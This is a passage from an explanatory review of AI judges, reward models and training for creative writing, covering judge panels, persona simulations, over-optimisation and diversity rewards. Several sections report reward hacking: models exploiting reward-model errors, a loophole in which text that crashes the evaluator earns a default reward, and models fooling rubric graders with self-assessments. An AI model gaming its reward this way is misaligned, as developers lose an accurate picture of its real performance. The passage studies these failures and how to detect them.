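Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, tried to model varied preferences more directly. They had ten AI judges score 2,000 answers from UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat responses. Each judge used a rubric for a different quality, such as truthfulness, clarity, conciseness or creativity. The researchers then trained a model to predict a preference score for each answer from its ten scores.

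The preference scores came from AI personas, not people. The researchers prompted a language model to rate each answer as one of 14 characters, including a child, a student, a professor and a chief executive, and picked a character at random for each answer. They trained the combiners on 80% of the answers and tested them on the rest. The measure is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the personas' scores that a combiner's predictions explain:

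| Way of combining the judges | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.353 |
| Plain mean of ten judges | 0.498 |
| Simple linear fit | 0.544 |
| Sum of a separate learned curve for each judge | 0.575 |
| Small neural network | 0.578 |

Sprejer and colleagues emphasize that the learned combiners improved on the plain mean by about 15%. Much of this improvement seems to come from putting the scores on the right scale. A judge panel that ranks answers correctly but scores them all two points too high gets a lower $R^2$. The linear fit mainly corrects such differences, and it accounts for over half of the gain. The neural network's $R^2$ is about 0.03 higher than the linear fit's.

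The large gap between the best single judge and the mean doesn't show that errors cancelled out, either, because each judge assessed only one quality and a panel of ten covered more of what the personas cared about. One judge with a rubric for all ten qualities would have been a fairer comparison.

The sum of curves lets a developer see how each judge contributes. Truthfulness, following instructions, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency mattered most, with creativity close behind. That order reflects general chat, where a false answer is usually worse than a dull one, and there is no reason to expect the same weights for fiction.

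The researchers also varied whose scores the combiner had to predict. The average of all 14 personas was easier to predict than any single persona. The sum of curves reached an $R^2$ of 0.695 for the average, compared with 0.575 for a randomly chosen persona. When they trained a separate combiner for each persona, the results ranged from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student.

The experiment shows that ten AI scores can predict another AI model's role-playing fairly well. The results look like the pattern in human ratings, but they can't show that the system recovered human disagreement, because the differences between personas such as the child and the chief executive come from a language model. Real children may disagree with each other more than the child persona disagrees with the professor, and a real reader's taste may have little to do with age or occupation.

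A simulated bias test has the same limitation, but it shows that a combiner can correct a predictable bias if it has reliable target scores to learn from. When the researchers distorted the judges' scores, for example by making them too generous, the plain mean's $R^2$ fell by up to 40%, while the learned combiners were fairly stable. Distorting the personas' scores did more damage. When half the personas avoided high and low ratings, $R^2$ fell below 0.40.

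### Can personas supply the missing disagreement?

Developers might still hope that personas make a panel more varied than different models do. Using different models alone doesn't guarantee variety. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, a 2026 study of essays from the Thai bar exam, compared three human examiners with 26 AI judges. On the disputed answers, one examiner gave marks of about 1 to 2 and the other two gave 6 to 8. If the AI judges had split in the same proportion, eight or nine would have sided with the stricter examiner. Instead, 22 sided with the other two, and none consistently marked in the stricter examiner's range.

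This evidence comes from only three examiners and a few disputed answers, and the answers were law essays rather than stories. But it shows how a panel of AI judges can overrepresent the majority view even when it includes many different models. A developer who saw only the AI marks would have had little sign that a qualified examiner considered the answers very poor.

Giving AI judges personas could restore a minority view if the developer knew which view was missing. A judge prompted to prefer ornate prose will probably do so. But the developer still has to decide how many judges should get that prompt, and if they guess 40%, the panel will simply reproduce that guess. Only human data can show whether 4% or 40% of readers prefer ornate prose.

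Personas based on real readers' histories are more promising than invented characters. *PREFINE* (2025), which generates stories for individual users, cites earlier work in which AI judges saw a reader's past interactions and partly predicted that reader's choices between stories or ratings of them. In Gordon and colleagues' jury experiment, learning about individual annotators also improved predictions much more than knowing their demographic groups. A panel of judges based on readers' histories would be another form of pluralistic reward model and would need much the same data.

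### Direct tests on creative work

Few published studies seem to compare several AI judges with several people on the same creative works. In Springboards' marketing study, three AI judges reproduced the professionals' rankings poorly, but the professionals had barely distinguished between the models. Most of the other evidence involves one AI judge or one person.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared one AI judge with the average of three human raters on images, outreach messages and acronyms that participants had made with AI help. The raters were members of the researchers' own lab. The estimate used earlier for a sixth designer can be adapted to ask how well a fourth rater would match the average of three:

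| Task | Two human raters | Fourth rater against the average (estimate) | AI judge against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Outreach messages | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Acronyms | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.16 |

The AI judge would be at least as useful as another person from the lab for rating images, but much less useful for rating messages and acronyms. A developer would most want extra raters for those tasks, because human agreement on them was also low.

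An AI judge can also agree with people on some qualities but not on surprise, the one that matters most for creativity. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), AI scores for human-written stories agreed only weakly with human scores, and the rank correlation for surprise was 0.01. A panel of AI judges won't correct this weakness if all of its models share it.

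*Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) used a panel of three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 and o3, to score analogies and blends of two ideas. One of the researchers rated 60 of them without seeing the panel's scores. The panel's majority matched 66% of that person's 150 judgements, and 75% of the 96 on which the three models were unanimous. That works out to about 50% of the 54 on which they split, so disagreement within the panel was a useful warning that its verdict might be wrong. But one person's ratings can't show whether the models split on the items that would divide people.

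*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. Seven undergraduates from English and psychology departments read 60 pairs of short stories. In each pair, one story came from a reasoning model (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and the other from a model without built-in reasoning (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). They chose the better story on each of five qualities, such as empathy and narrative complexity, and then overall.

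The AI panel was an ensemble of judges prompted with a mixture of personas. The researchers had tested several configurations on 97 older stories with human ratings and assigned each quality to the configuration that judged it best, rather than taking a vote. The ensemble's scores on those stories correlated with people's at 0.65, which is respectable, but the researchers had used the same ratings to choose the configurations.

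On the new pairs, the ensemble preferred the reasoning model's story in 89% of comparisons on individual qualities, while readers did so in 58%. When the researchers averaged the five qualities, the ensemble favored the reasoning model in 59 of the 60 pairs. That included 19 of the 20 DeepSeek pairs, where readers chose the reasoning model's story overall only 43% of the time. A majority vote probably wouldn't have helped, because each configuration tested alone preferred the reasoning models 78% to 96% of the time.

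The readers agreed barely more than chance would predict (alpha = 0.07). Pairs of readers made the same choice 53.8% of the time, so by the earlier formula no single score could have matched more than about 64% of individual choices. Always choosing the reasoning model's story would have matched 55% of the overall votes. The ensemble therefore had limited room to be more accurate, but its output gave almost no indication that readers disagreed.

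Some of the readers' disagreement was probably noise, because they had to choose even when they saw no difference. But one reader preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs and another in only 37%. With 60 pairs each, two people choosing at random would almost never differ by that much. So at least some readers had different tastes, which the ensemble's personas didn't reproduce.

The judges may have been responding to style. Stories with shorter sentences tended to get higher engagement scores, with a correlation of −0.70 between sentence length and score, and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences. This correlation doesn't prove that sentence length caused the preference. The five configurations agreed with one another far more than the readers did, so a developer who treated agreement between judges as a sign of accuracy would not have noticed a problem. The study recommends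 checking AI judges against people on the same kind of texts they will score, because success on older stories with larger differences in quality didn't carry over to closely matched ones.

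## What happens when a model is trained to score well on creativity

A reward model that predicts people's choices between existing stories can still mislead a developer who uses it to produce new ones. Selecting or training for a high score favors good stories, but it also favors stories that the reward model overrates. Over-optimisation happens when a developer raises the score so far that it stops tracking human judgement.

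### Picking the best of 64 drafts

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n selection, in which a writing model produces n drafts and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the score and the true quality of a draft (say, the average judgement of a large group of readers) both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5. The reward model would then pick the better of two random drafts two-thirds of the time, which is respectable for creative work.

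If we measure both in standard deviations, then

$$\text{quality} = 0.5 \times \text{score} + \text{remainder}$$

where the remainder is unrelated to the score. Selecting for a high score does nothing to the remainder, which still averages zero, so the chosen draft's expected quality is half its expected score.

| Drafts | Expected score of the chosen draft | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
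| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

Picking the highest-scoring of 64 drafts is still worthwhile, since it would be better than a new draft about 80% of the time. But a developer who trusted the score would expect twice the improvement that readers get, and the shortfall grows with the number of drafts. In LitBench's human study, readers only slightly preferred the highest-scoring of 64 stories to the lowest, so the correlation between scores and readers' judgements was probably well below 0.5.

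### Why further training can make stories worse

In this example, more drafts always help a little. Quality falls only if the relationship between score and quality changes at high scores. Suppose readers like a plot twist, and the reward model gives higher scores to stories with more twists. That works for ordinary drafts, which have one twist or none. But the highest scores may go to drafts with five twists, which readers find exhausting. You can't detect this problem from a correlation measured on ordinary drafts.

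Reinforcement learning increases the risk because it changes the writing model itself. Best-of-64 selection can only choose from what the model already writes. After training, the model may routinely produce stories it would almost never have written before, and nobody has checked the reward model on stories like these.

Researchers use KL divergence to measure how far a model has moved from its starting point. It is zero when every output is as likely as before. Choosing the best of n drafts produces a divergence of about $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 3.2 for 64 drafts and only 8.0 for 8,192. Reinforcement learning can produce a much larger divergence.

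Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed reward model in place of human judges, so that they could measure the "true" reward throughout training. It rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, $\alpha$ sets the early gains and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors overtake them. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the true reward peaks at 1.36 when $d$ is 2.7. By the time $d$ reaches 7.4, all the improvement is gone, though the score that the developer is watching may still be rising.

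*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on people's choices without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't solve overoptimization and may have made it worse.

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

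$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ is the KL divergence. Once $K$ passes $\log M$, the data can't support any further gain, and more training mostly exploits errors. They tested the part about data by training reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the highest true reward followed the predicted curve closely. According to the formula, 500 times as much data raises the limit by only about 40%.

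In that experiment, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "true" judgements, and the prompts included code and mathematics. The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added enough random noise to change a third of the labels. But random changes resemble careless votes rather than the votes of a minority of readers with different taste.

*StoryAlign* found that existing reward models were much less accurate when the best story was human-written than when all the candidates came from AI models, which suggests that the reward models favor AI writing. A writing model trained to score well with them would probably move further from human prose.

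### Novelty depends on other works

Creativity poses a further problem because a work is only novel in relation to other works. An idea becomes less novel as it is repeated, whereas correct grammar stays correct. Suppose a story narrated by a house delights readers and earns a high score. An ordinary reward model's score depends only on the prompt and the text, so the thousandth such story can score just as highly, long after readers have tired of the idea.

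Training can also make outputs repetitive when readers are divided. Developers usually balance the reward against the KL divergence to stop the model from changing too much. With the best possible balance, as Aouad and colleagues explain, each output's new probability is proportional to

$$\text{old probability} \times e^{k \times \text{score}}$$

where $k$ is larger if the developer allows more change. Suppose stories A and B represent two styles that the model initially uses equally often, and the reward model has learned the six-to-four split exactly, with a gap of 0.4. If $k$ is 1, the trained model will write in A's style 60% of the time. If $k$ is 10, it will do so 98% of the time. A reward model can therefore represent the split perfectly and still produce a writer that almost never serves the four readers who prefer B. If raters also favor typical text, training will amplify that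 preference too.

*Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026) measured how much current models repeat themselves. Fifteen models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each designed 160 app and web screens. The briefs came in pairs that shared a goal but differed in product type and content. Every model met over 90% of the criteria in its briefs, and human designers met 98%. But a model's two designs for a pair of briefs averaged 0.58 on a scale where 1 means completely distinct, compared with 0.90 for human designs. Even a model's designs for two unrelated tasks averaged only 0.81.

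Of all the models' designs, GPT-6 Astra's differed most from other companies' designs (0.65) but least from each other (0.47). Someone who saw one Astra design beside other companies' designs might call it original, but might not after seeing ten of Astra's.

These results come from Kombai, a company that sells a design tool, and rely on an automatic measure of similarity. The measure agreed fairly well with human labels on 100 pairs (AUC 0.85). The study doesn't show that training on rewards caused the repetition. Rusia and colleagues note that some researchers blame the earlier stage of training, in which models learn to predict likely text.

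### Rewarding variety

One remedy is to give each output a bonus for differing from the model's other outputs. Suppose readers rate stories in one style 8 out of 10 and those in a second style 7. Each story's reward is its rating plus a bonus of twice the fraction of the other stories that use the other style. If all the other stories are in the first style, a story in the second gets a reward of 9, while one in the first gets 8, so training shifts towards the second style. The second style's bonus shrinks as more stories use it, and both styles get the same reward, 8.5, when a quarter of the stories use the second.

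The diversity bonus lowers average quality from 8 to 7.75. That may be worthwhile for someone who wants twenty ideas to choose from, but someone who asks for one story gets a slightly worse one on average and never sees the variety. The size of the bonus also determines how common the second style becomes, regardless of how many readers prefer it, so a diversity reward can't replace a pluralistic reward model. If the measure of difference is crude, a model can also earn the bonus just by changing the characters' names.

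*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduces Darling, a method that combines a quality reward with a bonus for outputs that differ in meaning, not just in wording, as judged by a learned measure. Because Darling compares outputs the model produces during training, the bonus can shrink as a style becomes more common. On five benchmarks of instruction following and creative writing, models trained with Darling produced better and more novel outputs than models trained on quality alone. This suggests that variety doesn't always reduce quality, perhaps because a model that tries more approaches finds better ones. But benchmark scores don't show whether readers would notice the difference.

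### Who judged the trained models?

Researchers have also trained models to be more creative or to write better stories. *Training Emergent Joint Associations* (Singh, Singha and colleagues, 2025) rewarded unexpected connections between ideas. *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025) gave more weight in training to novel, varied and surprising answers. *Rewarding Creativity* used a generative reward model to train a model to write stories.

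| Experiment | Judges | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | An AI evaluator | Story scores rose by 10% to 13% |
| Ismayilzada and colleagues | Automatic measures, plus 15 people on one task | The best version beat all four comparison models in the human test |
| *Rewarding Creativity* | Human annotators, on 300 prompts | The trained writer won 72% of comparisons with its earlier version and lost 18% |

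#### The associative-thinking reward

Singh and colleagues used a language model to grade each output on how unusual its associations were, how many it contained, how varied they were and how fully it developed them. They refined the grading checklists with 50 human-annotated examples. The paper's text reports a correlation of 0.78 between the reward and human creativity ratings on a sample of stories, while its table lists 0.75, 0.78 and 0.80 for three different models.

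These correlations are high, but they don't show that readers preferred the stories written after training. The 10% to 13% improvement is in scores from the AI evaluator released with LitBench, and the researchers acknowledge that using similar language models for training and evaluation risks circularity. Counting associations and rewarding detail could also favor longer stories, even if they aren't more creative.

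#### Creative preference optimisation

Ismayilzada and colleagues started from direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to write the response people preferred and less likely to write the one they rejected. They multiplied the loss for each pair by a weight based on the preferred response:

$$w = \lambda_d \cdot \text{diversity} + \lambda_n \cdot \text{novelty} + \lambda_s \cdot \text{surprise} + \lambda_q \cdot \text{quality}$$

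Diversity is the response's average distance in meaning from the other preferred responses to the same prompt. Surprise is how improbable the response is according to another language model. The weights apply only to responses that people preferred, so the method doesn't directly reward nonsense such as random letters, even though it would be very surprising. The $\lambda$ values let a developer choose which qualities to emphasize.

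The training data consisted of 42,058 pairs of human answers to creativity tests. The method measures diversity among these answers, not among the model's own outputs, so the weights don't change if the model starts repeating itself.

Adding the quality weight improved quality on the automatic measures but reduced whichever other property the researchers were trying to increase. People's choices showed a similar trade-off. In 320 comparisons, participants chose the more creative ending for an unfinished sentence. The version trained for diversity, novelty and surprise beat all four comparison models, including GPT-4o, while the version also trained for quality did slightly worse.

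The human test used only four sentence openings. For each opening, the researchers selected the four of each model's 16 responses with the highest automatic creativity scores. Participants therefore did not see the model's typical output, and their judgements reflect both the training and the automatic selection.

Ismayilzada and colleagues also used NoveltyBench, an outside benchmark that counts how many distinct answers a model gives in ten attempts. Their models scored higher on novelty than any others on its leaderboard. Its quality scores are less independent of the training because they come from the same Skywork reward model that supplied the quality weight.

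The sample responses show how hard it is to train for novelty. Given the opening "At a sleepover we ...", GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash all wrote about building a fort from pillows or blankets. None of the trained models did, but three of the ten versions trained on the preference pairs wrote about conducting or joining an experiment. About 40% of those pairs came from tasks about designing experiments, forming hypotheses or asking research questions. There is only one response per model, so this may be a coincidence, but training may also have replaced one cliché with another.

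The researchers also noticed that the trained models were more likely to produce unsafe or toxic responses, even when the prompt didn't ask for them. Some of the training data came from tests of "malevolent creativity", such as inventing ways to take revenge.

#### A story writer judged by people

*Rewarding Creativity* offers the best evidence that readers can benefit. Its reward model was trained partly on over 4,000 pairs of stories judged by professional screenwriters. It matched screenwriters' choices on 68% of 500 test pairs, compared with 54% for a standard Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to write stories, having already trained it on excerpts from published novels. The reward model compared each new story with a randomly chosen one from the same group, and the new story received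 +1 if it won and −1 if it lost.

Annotators then compared the finished writer's stories with those of other models:

| Compared with | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same writer before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| A writer trained with a standard reward model | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

The researchers also trained a writer with the same reinforcement-learning method but the weaker reward model. The full version won 62.7% of comparisons with it, so the more accurate reward model produced the better writer. Even a scorer that is wrong roughly a third of the time can lead to a substantial improvement.

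These win rates measure which story annotators preferred overall, not which was more creative. If the annotators shared the screenwriters' taste, other readers might have been less enthusiastic. Annotators also compared stories one pair at a time, so a writer that used the same successful plot for every prompt could still have done well.

### When the reward is a rubric

Some developers use rubric scores as the reward. *Writer-R1* (2026), which trains models for open-ended writing, has an AI evaluator score each item in a rubric, then divides the total by the maximum possible score to get the reward. If the scoring fails, the text receives a default reward of 0.4. This creates a loophole, because a model whose text would otherwise earn 0.3 could get a higher reward by writing something that makes the evaluator fail, though this may never happen in practice.

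*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which models learned to fool evaluators by adding long assessments of their own answers. It also cites evidence that a fixed rubric becomes outdated as the model changes. This should be a particular problem for creativity. An item such as "contains an unexpected image" helps to distinguish stories when few of them have one, but not once training has led the model to put one in every story.

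*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a second judge to detect such problems. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same outputs. If the training judge increasingly accepts criteria that the stronger judge rejects, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge. The stronger judge can be wrong too, as the paper acknowledges, and the comparison won't reveal errors that both judges share.

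### Training for readers who disagree

None of these experiments trained a writing model with a pluralistic reward model or a judge panel's split verdicts, then tested its writing on readers with different tastes. Ismayilzada and colleagues trained only on responses whose raters fully agreed, and acknowledge that this may hide real disagreement. *Rewarding Creativity* also discarded AI-labeled pairs on which the labeling models disagreed. The closest test is Maerten and colleagues' experiment with tailored image prompts, but it didn't train the image generator.

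A direct test would train two copies of the same writing model, one on a pooled score and the other on a pluralistic reward. New readers would then judge several stories from each, and the researchers would report each reader's results as well as the total, since the total doesn't show how results differ between readers. For example, the writing model in *Rewarding Creativity* lost 17.5% of comparisons with its earlier version. Those losses could have been spread evenly across the annotators, or a few annotators could have disliked the new style nearly every time.
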